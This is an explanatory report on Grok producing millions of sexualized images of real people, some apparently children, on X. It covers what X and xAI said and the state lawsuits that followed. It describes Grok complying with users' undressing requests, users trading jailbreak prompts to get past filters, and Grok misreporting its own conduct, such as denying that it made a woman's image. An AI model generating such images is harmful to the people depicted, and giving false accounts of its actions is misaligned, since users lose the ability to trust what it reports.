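# Grok's safeguards against sexualized images of real people: what X and xAI promised, and what Virginia and Oregon allege

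## What are Grok, X Safety and the companies being sued?

Grok is an AI chatbot that answers questions, writes text, and makes or alters pictures and video. Elon Musk's company xAI built it, and Musk launched it in 2023 and distributes it through X, formerly Twitter (Insurance Journal, 2026). In December 2025 and January 2026, people on X used Grok to turn ordinary photographs of real people, some of them apparently children, into sexualized images. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) cites an estimate from the later lawsuits of about three million such images. X and xAI responded with restrictions and public statements about safety. On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued, alleging that the safety statements misled consumers. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

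A state attorney general is the state's chief lawyer, who represents it in court and enforces many of its laws for the public. In a consumer protection suit, the attorney general asks a civil court to find that a business misled customers about what it offers, and to order it to stop, pay, or both. These cases therefore depend largely on exactly what a company told people its product would not do, and where it said so. Attorneys general can also press a company without suing it. In January 2026, Virginia and Oregon were among 35 attorney general offices that sent xAI a joint letter, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office. The letter asked how xAI would stop Grok from producing sexualized images of real people, remove existing ones, act against the users responsible, and let people on X decide whether Grok may edit what they post.

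### Where people use Grok

Grok runs in several places, and most of the later argument about promises depends on this. On X, users can tag the @Grok account with an instruction in a public post or reply, including a reply to somebody else's photograph. During the wave of images, the account answered in public, so the altered picture appeared in the same thread as the original, where the person in it and everyone else reading could see it. X also has a Grok tab for private conversations, and Grok has its own app and website outside X. In these private settings, the picture goes only to the person who asked for it, and nobody else learns of it unless that person shares it.

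A restriction on one way of using Grok can be genuine and leave the others unchanged. StateScoop's *Baltimore sues X, claiming Grok lacks 'meaningful guardrails' for explicit deepfakes* quotes X's January 2026 announcement, which included a ban on certain edits by the Grok account on X. Virginia alleges that users could still make non-consensual sexualized images through the standalone app and the website, according to the Associated Press article *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026).

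Sexualized images may also come from outside apps that run on xAI's model. Three Tennessee teenagers brought a class action against xAI in March 2026 over sexual images and videos that someone had made of them as minors. According to OPB's *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (2026), the perpetrator used neither Grok nor X, but the plaintiffs claim the material was made with an unnamed outside app that ran on xAI's model. If they are right, only a safeguard in the model itself or in xAI's dealings with the app's makers could have made a difference to them, since filters on X or in the Grok app would not have applied.

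X Safety is the @Safety account on X, where the platform's safety team publishes its policies and announcements. When the team announced limits on Grok there, the operator of X was describing software that a sister business had built and also offered outside X.

### Grok Imagine and spicy mode

Grok Imagine is Grok's tool for generating and editing images and video, and spicy mode is a setting in it that xAI marketed for sexual or nude content. Wired's report *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* describes the mode as producing raunchy material with fewer safety filters. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*, the states allege that users could use the mode to turn an existing photograph of a real person into a sexual or nude image or video.

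Virginia points out that xAI advertised Grok from the outset, before the "spicy" setting existed, as willing to "answer spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems", though at that stage the phrase referred to conversation.

xAI brought out Grok Imagine, with spicy mode in it, in about August 2025. The lawsuits give several dates for what followed, and they do not quite match. The city of Baltimore, which sued Musk's companies in March 2026, alleges that X made a clothing-removal feature free to its users in August 2025 and that Grok 4.1, a new version released that November, expanded the image tools. Virginia alleges that image generation and editing reached all users in December 2025. These are probably separate steps in one widening of access, but a reader who meets "launched in August" in one document and "launched in December" in another should not assume that either is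 a mistake.

The "put her in a bikini" requests that spread across X in the new year were instructions in plain words, and many went to the @Grok account. Switching off spicy mode alone would not have dealt with them.

### Nudification, NCII and CSAM

Nudification means using AI to make a clothed person in a photograph appear undressed or nearly so. The software replaces the clothes with an invented body that matches the pose and lighting. It keeps the real face, so anyone who knows the person will recognize them.

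Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means nude or sexual images made or shared without the consent of the person shown. It includes both real images, such as a private photograph that a former partner leaks, and fabricated ones. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) includes AI-generated sexual images of children. Consent is irrelevant to whether an image is CSAM because children cannot give it.

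An image can be non-consensual and sexualized without nudity. Suppose a woman posts a photograph of herself in office clothes and a stranger has Grok put her in a bikini. She might wear a bikini on a beach, but she did not choose to appear in one here. The stranger made the change to display her body, and if he asked in a public reply, her acquaintances may see the result. A holiday picture in the same bikini that she took and posted herself would raise no objection. In *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*, the Office of the Attorney General for the District of Columbia similarly objects both to pictures in which Grok "undressed" people and to those that placed them in suggestive scenes. X's January announcement also covered "revealing clothing such as bikinis".

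This makes it harder to count the images and to write rules about them. A ban on nudity doesn't cover a photo edited to put someone in a bikini, while a ban on swimwear also covers ordinary holiday photos. An estimate of "sexualized images" will be larger than an estimate of nude ones, so the two are not interchangeable. The distinction matters even more for images of children, because whether a clothed but sexualized picture of a child is illegal depends on the statute and the particular picture. A figure for sexualized images of children is alarming, but it is not a count of crimes.

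### Where an image editor can refuse

To edit a photograph, a user supplies it or points to it and types an instruction. The software passes both to an image model, which produces a new picture, and the service shows that picture to the user or posts it. A company can put a check at each step, but each check has its own weakness.

The cheapest safeguard is to screen the request. A list of banned words, or a classifier (a model that labels a request or an image as allowed or prohibited), can block a request to undress somebody before the system generates an image. Screening fails when users find a harmless-sounding way to ask for the same thing. Prompts written to get past a system's limits are called jailbreaks, and Virginia alleges that users openly traded them for Grok and that Musk's companies did not promptly address the problem.

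Screening an uploaded photograph can establish that it probably shows a real person, that it shows someone who looks under age, or that it matches a known abuse image. It can't establish whether the person consented, because a photograph of the user contains the same kind of information as a photograph of a colleague. To be safe at this stage, a service has to refuse a whole class of edits, such as any that leave a real person in less clothing, and accept complaints from people who were editing pictures of themselves.

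The model itself may also refuse a request. Developers train models to decline some requests and steer them further with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions supplied along with the user's message. Virginia alleges that Grok's published system prompt included instructions to "assume good intent" and not to treat words such as "teenage" or "girl" as necessarily meaning a minor. In an image editor, these instructions loosen the check on requests where the age or purpose is in doubt, though either one alone might be reasonable for a chatbot that refuses too much. Virginia also argues that most major AI developers designed their products to be unable to produce sexualized images, which would make later checks less important.

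Screening the output means running a classifier on the finished picture before anyone receives it. This catches nudes produced from innocent prompts. It works less well on edits that put a person in a bikini, because the finished picture could pass for a real beach photograph. The check has to compare it with the original to detect that clothes were removed.

The last safeguard, removal after posting, applies only to published images, which other people may already have seen or saved. Removal can also be incomplete. The Record reports that, according to the lawsuits, many of the images of children that researchers found on X could still be reached at separate web addresses after they were removed.

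Companies also use measures that do not examine the picture. A paywall limits a function to subscribers, a geoblock switches it off for users in particular countries or regions, and an account penalty punishes the user afterwards. A subscriber in a country or region without a geoblock can still get the same picture unless a content check stops it.

### Who owns X and xAI

X and xAI started as separate companies under Musk. xAI acquired X Holdings, the parent of the social network, effective 28 March 2025. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired X.AI Holdings, and with it both businesses, effective 2 February 2026. The dates come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the paperwork a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public.

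When the wave of images began, and when X made its January announcement, xAI owned X and SpaceX owned neither. SpaceX became the parent company a few weeks later. In its accounts, SpaceX treats both acquisitions as deals between entities under common control, and it has recast its past results to include the two businesses. This accounting treatment does not settle who must answer in court for what X and xAI told the public.

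The developer has since changed its name twice. It became SpaceXAI on 6 July 2026, according to the Taiwanese report *xAI 更名 SpaceXAI，馬斯克瞄準太空 AI 算力市場* (TechNews, 2026); Moon (2026) covered the change the next day in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. On 4 October, after President Trump called for a shift to the term "Super Intelligence", Musk said SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI, short for SpaceX Super Intelligence (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). The new name was in use by the time the states sued. Documents from January call the same developer xAI.

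Both states are suing several Musk companies and subsidiaries, including SpaceX, the social network X and SpaceX Super Intelligence. X's corporate name is X Corp., and OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) uses that name. The City of Baltimore (2026) had already divided the group more finely in its complaint of 24 March 2026, which listed Space Exploration Technologies Corp. (SpaceX's full name), X Corp., x.AI Corp. and x.AI LLC. These distinctions matter in a case about misleading statements because the company that published a promise, the company that built the product and the company that now owns them both are separate legal entities.

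The Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026), the press release that announced the suit, uses "xAI" to mean SpaceX's AI and social media subsidiaries together. Its statements about what xAI did may therefore concern X.

SpaceX told investors that it had about 550 million monthly active users in March 2026, of whom 117 million used Grok's AI features, according to the TechCrunch report *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026). The larger figure covers Grok and X together. Social Media Today treats it as the audience of X alone and calculates that about 21% of X's users use Grok, but the share could be lower because the 117 million may include people who use only Grok's app or website. The 117 million also includes people who use Grok for ordinary conversation rather than image editing. Neither figure measures how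 many people the images could harm, because someone without an X or Grok account can still appear in a photograph that another person uploads.

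## What happened on X in December 2025 and January 2026?

### From the release to the paywall

Requests for the @Grok account to undress women grew after August 2025 and escalated throughout December, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European nonprofit AI Forensics. Late that month, X opened image editing to all users. In Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed against xAI on 23 January, a South Carolina woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that premium users had been able to create or edit images by tagging the account since about August 2024, and that all X users could do so from 24 December 2025. *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research* (Gilmour, 2026) gives 29 December as the launch date of the editing feature.

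The two dates may refer to different controls. The City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026) also describes an "edit image" button, which let users alter a picture in an existing post or upload one to alter.

On 28 December, Grok generated a sexualized picture of two girls aged about 12 to 16. AI Forensics lists the incident under that date in its timeline and includes the text of the @Grok account's acknowledgment. The two largest counts of sexualized images in this wave start on 29 and 31 December, so neither includes this case.

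On 31 December, Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini, and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on it. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, found that the @Grok account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times as many. Musk's posts plausibly triggered the rise, though free editing was only days old and might have spread quickly without them.

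The trend began with famous people and soon reached private ones, according to PetaPixel's *Sickening Photo Trend on X Sees Women’s Clothing Being Removed by Grok* (2026). Some users uploaded photographs that had never been on X to have Grok put the person in a bikini. Deepfake Watch reported that Reuters journalists counted 102 attempts in ten minutes to undress women. The requests became more extreme in the first week of January. Jane Doe's lawyers say they went from ordinary bikinis to transparent ones, and then to bikinis made of dental floss.

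X limited image generation by the @Grok account to paying users on 8 January (9 January in several reports), and the number of images fell sharply. On 14 January, X announced that the account would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. AI Forensics found that people in minimal attire appeared in about half of its sample from the turn of the year, but in fewer than 10% of the account's images by 13 and 14 January.

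### Why an editor inside a social network made abuse easier

Software that undresses people in photographs had existed for years before December 2025. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, divide its earlier use into four steps: the abuser had to find a capable tool, obtain and upload a photograph of the target, generate the fake in private, and then publish it somewhere else. Each step took some effort or skill, and the abuser might stop after making the picture but before showing it to anyone.

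A single public reply on X did all of this because the photograph, the tool and the audience were in the same thread. The person who typed "put her in a bikini" didn't need an account on another service or a copy of the picture.

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), the first data report from AI Forensics, shows that people overwhelmingly called on Grok under somebody else's post. Of 50,000 posts mentioning @Grok between 25 December and 1 January, 95.3% were replies, and in 97.5% of instances the person replying was not the author of the original post. These figures cover every kind of request, including ordinary questions, and at least a quarter of the mentions asked for an image. In several cases involving teenagers, a girl had posted her own picture with a harmless request, such as to be shown as a ballerina. Other users then replied with instructions to sexualize her, and Grok complied.

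Because the posts were public, users could also see which prompts had worked and copy them. A doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin examined about 500 posts and found that nearly three-quarters were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. The Guardian reported that users coached one another on prompts and suggested further changes to pictures Grok had already made. *Grok'd*, by the research group Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), reports that more than half of the abusive requests CIR collected used similar or repeated language, including dozens of near-identical prompts.

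Many other "nudify" apps were available, as some users said in defense of the trend, but that doesn't explain its scale. Conger and colleagues compare the wave with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 individuals at its peak in 2023. The comparison is inexact because one figure counts a forum's whole collection of videos and the other counts nine days of still images, and a video takes more work to make. Even so, over those nine days the @Grok account posted more sexualized images of women on an average day than the forum had videos at its peak.

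### The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate

The figure of three million images comes from a study published on 22 January 2026 by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that researches online hate and disinformation. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its collection of data from X. A court dismissed the suit, and his appeal was pending when the study appeared. This dispute is a reason to look closely at the study's method, which is fairly simple.

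CCDH randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok publicly posted on X between 29 December and 8 January. It classed 12,995 (65%) as sexualized and 101 (0.5%) as sexualized images of people who were likely children. Applying those shares to all the images gave estimates of 3,002,712 sexualized images and 23,338 sexualized images of likely children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

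CCDH defined "sexualized" broadly, to include photorealistic images of a person in a sexual position, angle or situation, images of a person in "underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing", and images showing sexual fluids. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that CCDH did not take the prompts into account. CCDH's total therefore includes pictures that Grok invented from a text description as well as edits of real photographs. It would also include pictures that users made of themselves in swimwear, so the number made without somebody's consent must be lower than the estimated three million, by an unknown amount.

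An AI tool helped label the images. A CCDH spokesperson told South West Londoner that the estimate came from a "manually reviewed, representative sample", which suggests that people checked at least some of the tool's labels.

Many news reports quoted rates calculated from the image totals and the length of the period. The 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, counting both ends, contain 15,840 minutes, so three million images is about 190 a minute. They contain 950,400 seconds, so 23,338 images that appeared to show children is one every 41 seconds. These are averages over a period that began slowly, so the rate was higher on the busiest days.

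Some later accounts get details of the study wrong. In its report on how Virginia and Oregon use the study in their lawsuits, The Record calls CCDH the "Center for Countering Digital Harm" and gives the period as eight days. Three million images in eight days would be about 260 a minute, over a third more than the rate CCDH found.

#### How firm is the figure for children?

The estimate of 23,000 images is based on 101 found in a random sample of 20,000. The full set contained 4.62 million images, so each one in the sample represents about 231. Another random sample of the same size would probably have contained a somewhat different number. For a category this rare, the standard error of the count is close to its square root, which here is about 10. A 95% range is about two standard errors either way, or 81 to 121 images in the sample, which corresponds to roughly 19,000 to 28,000 in the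 full set.

The larger estimate is much more precise because it is based on nearly 13,000 pictures. The same calculation gives a sampling error of about 30,000 either way, or 1%.

Neither range accounts for labelling mistakes, which matter more for the count of children. People and software both find it hard to tell whether a real face on an invented body shows someone aged 17 or 19. Mislabelling one in every thousand sexualized adults as a child would add about 13 pictures to the 101. Mislabelling children as adults would make the count too low. The order of magnitude looks sound, but the last three digits of 23,338 are not reliable.

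The Internet Watch Foundation, the British body that classifies child sexual abuse material for law enforcement, said in early January that it had found criminal images of girls aged 11 to 13 on the dark web, allegedly made with Grok. Bloomberg Law's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk’s Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that the foundation considered these images clearly illegal, "unlike anything it found generated by the Grok chatbot on X". The foundation had not reviewed millions of images, so this doesn't show that X carried no illegal images.

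CCDH also found that 29 of the 101 pictures were still publicly accessible in posts on X on 15 January, Gilmour reports. One was a schoolgirl's selfie that Grok had altered to show her in a bikini. By then the pictures were between 7 and 17 days old. The Record describes them as available a week or more after somebody had "flagged" them, but CCDH's dates show only how long ago Grok had posted them. The difference matters because leaving such a picture up for a week after a complaint would be a worse failure than not finding it for a week.

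### Why other counts give different totals

Three other groups published measurements that can stand beside CCDH's, though they examined different days and different material.

| Source | Period | Material | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH, from The Decoder | 29 December to 8 January | Random sample of 20,000 images | 65% sexualized (men, women or children) |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 images | At least 41% sexualized images of women |
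| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| CIR | One hour on 7 January | 1,625 requests for abusive edits | 72% concerned women, and 98% of those were sexualized |

Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They applied the 41% to the 4.4 million images posted from 31 December to 8 January, and estimated that 1.8 million were sexual images of women. CCDH's estimate is 1.2 million higher.

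The two extra days in CCDH's study explain little of that gap. Its full set held only about 200,000 more images, so even if all of them were sexualized, a gap of a million would remain. The exclusion of men matters more. Bouchaud found that 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women. If the same share held for CCDH's three million, about 2.4 million would show women or girls. The remaining difference of about 600,000 probably comes from different definitions, since CCDH counted any swimwear and the Times journalists described their figure as conservative. This reconciliation is rough because Bouchaud's sample comes mostly from earlier days, but it suggests that the two estimates are compatible.

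Two percent of the images in Bouchaud's sample showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, regardless of clothing. A manual check of that group found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample. CCDH's share was more than three times as large, a difference too big to be due to chance. CCDH's definition also included sexual poses and boys, and its sample ran through the first week of January, when the requests grew more extreme. Bouchaud warned against generalizing beyond the images collected.

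CIR's analysts searched for keywords, which is a good way to find abusive requests, but their percentages do not show how common those requests were in Grok's use as a whole. The sample is more useful for comparing how the abuse differed by sex. Two-thirds of the requests about men were sexualized too, but many were designed to ridicule the man, for instance by making him fat or dressing him in humiliating clothes.

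Estimates of the rate also varied. The researcher Genevieve Oh followed the @Grok account for 24 hours on 5 and 6 January and counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour. The Times estimate works out at about 8,300 an hour and CCDH's at about 11,400. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, reported about one nonconsensual sexualized image a minute on 31 December, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. This rate is far lower, but Copyleaks was describing only the stream of images it observed near the start of the surge, and was trying to count nonconsensual ones.

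No published count includes the images people made in private on Grok's app and website. AI Forensics analyzed two thousand user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity and was much more explicit than what the @Grok account posted. That sample can't support an estimate of all the sexualized images Grok produced during these weeks, so the total is unknown.

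### What the people in the pictures reported

Most of the people shown were not famous. Bouchaud found recognizable public figures in only 6% of the images, although CCDH's sample included Taylor Swift, Kamala Harris and Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch.

Jane Doe's account is the most detailed. She alleges that she posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on 2 January and woke the next day to find that Grok had publicly posted a version of it in a revealing bikini. Nothing marked the picture as artificial, and she worried that her employer and coworkers would see it and think she had taken it herself. She reported it to X, which she says refused to remove it, and then complained to Grok in the chat interface. By her account, Grok denied having made the image, claimed that it couldn't generate or edit images at all, and called what had happened "invasive". She kept reporting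 the picture several times a day. X removed it on the third day, after more than a hundred people had viewed it, and she lost about five hours' pay dealing with it. No court has tested these claims, but they describe a problem that the statistics miss, which is that it can take days to get X to remove a picture that Grok made in seconds.

The City of Baltimore quotes another woman, who said users had Grok undress her in a picture and then alter it further, until she appeared naked except for a piece of string and with a gag in her mouth. Conger and colleagues quote a woman who replied "Immediately delete this" to an image of herself on 5 January. Deepfake Watch describes an Indian woman, given the pseudonym Nisha, whom users targeted with such images after she criticized the trend. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, said users had altered photographs of her, including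 one from her childhood, and sued xAI on 15 January.

Indicator reports that Grok generated an image putting a bikini on the body of Renée Good, whom an immigration agent had killed in Minneapolis on 7 January.

CIR's analysts also noticed several bystanders asking, under altered versions of wedding photographs and professional portraits, why the woman had posted a picture of herself at all. People have long asked a similar question of women whose former partners leaked private photographs. Here the originals were ordinary pictures of the kind social networks are made for sharing, and women could follow the implied advice only by no longer posting pictures of their faces.

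### The first national responses

Governments responded within days. French authorities opened an investigation into Grok's sexual deepfakes on 2 January, according to AI Forensics, though *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes this as widening an earlier inquiry into X. India's technology ministry demanded that X remove unlawful content, punish the users responsible, and review how it built and governed Grok. On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general opened another on 14 January.

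On 10 January, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok. Malaysia followed the next day, though AI Forensics lists both blocks under 12 January. The Philippines blocked it on 16 January, then restored access on 21 January after xAI committed to removing certain tools. Malaysia restored access on 23 January after X announced further safety measures, and Indonesia lifted its block on 1 February.

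## Who apologised, and what did the companies say?

The apology that many news outlets reported at the start of January 2026 was text that Grok generated at a user's request. None of the public statements by X, xAI or Musk quoted in coverage of the images contains an apology for them. The closest is a second-hand report from India, where unnamed officials said that X had accepted a mistake. The common claim that "X Safety and xAI apologized" seems to come from treating the chatbot's words as the company's.

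### The apology a user ordered

Grok's apology was for the picture of two girls that it had posted on 28 December. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) reports that a user prompted Grok to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". The @Grok account replied with a short letter, addressed "Dear Community", that began "I deeply regret", called the incident "a failure in safeguards" and said xAI was reviewing the matter. The Daily Beast dates the letter to Wednesday, 31 December, but the post embedded in IBTimes UK's *Grok Issues Apologies After Generating Sexualised Images of Minors, Admitting 'Safeguard Failures'* (2026) is dated 1 January, probably because of time zones.

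Another user then asked for "a defiant non-apology". Grok wrote a second letter to the community, dismissing the picture as "just pixels" and suggesting that people who couldn't handle innovation should "maybe log off". Other users had the apology rewritten in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, a comic character from Star Wars. Because Grok wrote both letters at users' request, neither is good evidence of whether xAI was sorry.

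A language model produces text that fits the request, so it can write a corporate apology with the usual regretful tone, description of the fault and promise to do better without any information from the company. Nothing in the exchange suggests that Grok had access to information about whether xAI's staff were reviewing anything at that moment. Even the girls' ages, which many reports repeat as 12 to 16, are an estimate from the same generated letter.

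### "Isolated cases" and "lapses in safeguards"

On 1 January, a user asked whether Grok had been making sexualized images of minors. According to Axios' *Elon Musk's Grok under fire for generating explicit AI images of minors* (2026), Grok's account acknowledged "isolated cases" in which users had asked for and received them. The City of Baltimore quotes the whole post in a footnote to its complaint, including an ending that most news reports left out: "(214 chars)". This looks like a leftover from an instruction to keep the reply short, and a press officer is unlikely to have published it. The count is also wrong, since the text the city quotes is about 260 characters long.

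The word "isolated" was a worse error, given the Center for Countering Digital Hate's later estimate of about 23,000 sexualized images of likely children.

The post most often quoted as the company's admission came the next day. NewsNation's *Musk’s AI chatbot Grok apologizes after generating sexualized image of young girls* (2026) reports that, after another user raised concerns, the @Grok account posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". This was again a chatbot's reply to a member of the public, although the "we" makes it sound like a statement from xAI. Mediaite's *Musk’s Grok Says It Created Images Of ‘Minors In Minimal Clothing’* quotes another post from that day, in which Grok based its account of the lapses on "recent reports from sources like The Guardian". The confirmation was therefore at least partly circular, since Grok generated a summary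 of journalists' reports of the abuse, and other journalists then presented that summary as an admission.

By Jane Doe's account, Grok also generated the opposite answer when it denied having made the picture of her.

KnowTechie reports that a technical employee at xAI publicly acknowledged the problem and said the team was working on "tightening" Grok's guardrails. This is similar to the chatbot's posts about lapses but is better evidence, because an employee could know what colleagues were doing. It is only one person's remark, though, and it included no apology or detail about the fault. Even so, Techdirt went slightly too far in writing on 7 January that there was no evidence at all that Musk or xAI thought anything had failed.

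### What reporters heard from the companies

The companies said almost nothing. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026), published on 2 January, found no official acknowledgement in the feeds of Grok, xAI, X Safety or Musk, and its reporters could not reach xAI. When Reuters asked xAI for comment, it received the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies", according to The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*. CNBC received the same message. Because the reply was automatic, it is weak evidence of a denial, though it does show how xAI had chosen to deal with the press. Nearly three weeks later, X and xAI also did not answer a request from Conger and colleagues.

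Many news stories used the chatbot's posts in place of a company statement. CP24 ran the Reuters story under the headline *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of ‘minors in minimal clothing’* (2026), and Newsweek's headline said that Grok "apologizes". NewsNation used the same verb in its headline, although its article explains that a user had asked for the apology. *Elon Musk company bot apologizes for sharing sexualized images of children*, Christopher's story for the Los Angeles Times, did identify the speaker as a bot. In the Arizona Daily Star's version, however, a sentence saying that xAI had not responded is followed directly by "Its chatbot posted an apology", as if the apology stood in for the company's response. The Daily Beast's headline said that X itself had admitted the problem, but the quotations below it came from the chatbot. KnowTechie attributed the word "lapse" to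 "the company".

The Present Age argues that such headlines helped xAI because readers thought someone at the company had found the fault and was fixing it, while the people who had built and released the tool explained nothing. Techdirt notes that Reuters later changed its headline, but most of the others were still online on 7 January.

The City of Baltimore has since repeated this confusion in a court complaint, where it says the companies "admitted" lapses through posts on Grok's public account. The city could better argue that the companies are responsible for those posts, because they let the account publish under Grok's name and a company may have to answer for what its chatbot tells customers, just as it does for other product faults. But that responsibility would not be evidence that anyone at xAI had identified a lapse by 2 January, as an admission would be.

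### X Safety's statement of 3 January

India had already given X a deadline when X Safety made its statement. The order of 2 January gave the company 72 hours to report back, according to *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026). The Arizona Daily Star reports that X risked losing its legal immunity in India if it did not comply.

Musk responded first, on 3 January, in a reply to a post defending Grok. Rediff's *Anyone using Grok to make illegal content will* (2026) reports that he said people using Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". IBTimes UK's *'Not Kidding'* (2026) shows that he followed this with "We're not kidding". X Safety then quoted Musk's post and repeated his sentence, changing "using" to "using or prompting", according to Roboin's *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging*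 (2026). X Safety added that X removes illegal content, including CSAM, permanently suspends accounts and works with law enforcement where necessary. X's Global Government Affairs account issued the same text, as The Hitavada's *X To remove illegal content, permanently ban offending users* reports.

This statement was the first official response from X's safety team, and Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) says it offered no apology for how Grok worked. It also announced no changes to the software. Its warning covered only illegal content, and whether it is illegal to create an image of an adult in a bikini without her consent depends on where she lives. The statement therefore left unclear whether X would act on such images.

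The comparison with uploading also overlooks the companies' part in making the picture. Somebody who uploads an illegal picture already has it and publishes it himself. When somebody gave the @Grok account a photograph and an instruction, the companies' own software made the new picture and published it. The user may well deserve the same penalty in both cases, but the company could have prevented the picture from existing only in the second, by having its product refuse.

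NewsNation reports that X suspended the account behind the picture of 28 December. The suspension fits the position in the statement, and so do the new terms of service that X introduced on 15 January, which Roboin says make users responsible for the AI content they create. Suspending people who ask for sexual images of children is plainly right, but it doesn't prevent someone else from making the same request.

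### What Musk and X's head of product posted during the wave

Musk's earlier posts had been jokes. According to the City of Baltimore, he replied "Perfect" when Grok produced the picture of him in a bikini on 31 December. The city argues that Musk was signalling to users that such edits were acceptable and funny. He had consented to a joke about himself, but the women in other people's requests had not consented to being edited. On 2 January he wrote that he couldn't stop laughing at a Grok picture of a toaster in a bikini. Techdirt adds that he repeatedly shared other people's Grok creations, including one that mocked the complaints by having Grok "put clothes on" a scantily clad woman.

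He also welcomed the growth in X's use, according to *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). X's head of product, Nikita Bier, posted on 6 January that a four-day surge in traffic had produced the highest engagement in the company's history. Bier did not mention the images, and Conger and colleagues do not establish how much of the traffic the images caused. But these posts were among the few public statements X's leaders made that week, and they would have given users little reason to think the company was worried.

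Musk's tone changed from amusement to complaint as pressure from governments grew. *The Grok Nudify Controversy* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) quotes him calling efforts to stop the images an "excuse for censorship". He was responding to the British government, whose prime minister had raised the possibility of banning X.

### The reported admission to India

X's first answer to India described its policies for taking down misleading posts and non-consensual sexual images. The government found the answer inadequate and asked what X had done and how it would prevent a repeat, according to Deccan Herald. On Sunday, 11 January, government sources told the Press Trust of India, a news agency, that X had accepted its mistake and would comply with Indian law. They said X had blocked about 3,500 pieces of content and deleted more than 600 accounts, and would not allow obscene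 imagery in future. Firstpost's *Sexually implicit images by Grok* (2026) carried the agency's story under a headline saying that X "admits" a mistake.

Unlike the chatbot's posts, this account describes something that people at X apparently told a regulator. But the words come from unnamed officials, who had an interest in presenting the exchange as a success, and the reports do not quote any letter from X. The numbers are specific enough to suggest that X did report back on its enforcement. "Accepted its mistake" may be a fair summary of what X wrote, or the officials may have read an admission into a promise to obey the law.

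X also admitted less than the headlines suggest. According to ThePrint's *‘3,500 obscene posts & 600 accounts blocked’* (2026), it acknowledged lapses in its "content moderation standards". Moderation usually means finding and removing what people have posted, so X could concede that it moderated badly without conceding that it released an image editor that should have refused the requests. X accepted the mistake in correspondence with a ministry, which is not the same as apologizing to the people in the pictures. X and xAI may have gone further in what they told other governments or parliaments, but the Indian reports are the only sign of an admission by either company in January.

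### Musk's denial of 14 January

Tom's Guide's *I'm not aware of it* calls Musk's 14 January post his clearest reply up to then. He wrote that he knew of no "naked underage images" from Grok, and put the number at "literally zero". He added that Grok "does not spontaneously generate images" but makes them only when users ask, a passage NDTV's *Literally Zero* also quotes. He also said Grok was programmed to refuse illegal requests.

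As TechRadar points out, Musk denied something that critics had mostly not alleged. The complaints about children on X were largely about pictures in underwear, bikinis or other minimal clothing, and those complaints could be accurate even if Musk's statement was true. Some news reports described his denial as broader than it was. *Elon Musk denies claims Grok generated illegal child sexual content* (Etyang, 2026) says he insisted there was "literally zero" evidence of illegal images of minors, but he had written only about naked images and what he himself knew. A picture of a child can be illegal without full nudity, and the Internet Watch Foundation had already publicly reported criminal images allegedly made with Grok when Musk posted.

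Etyang reports that Musk conceded that "hacking" of Grok's prompts could sometimes produce something unexpected, and said the company fixed such cases immediately as bugs. His account attributes failures to unusually determined users, but requests like "put her in a bikini" needed no trick.

In a second post that day, Musk said that with adult content switched on, Grok was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of "imaginary adult humans (not real ones)" (reproduced in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, Popular AI, 2026). This rule excluded nude pictures of real people but did not cover requests to put a real person in a bikini.

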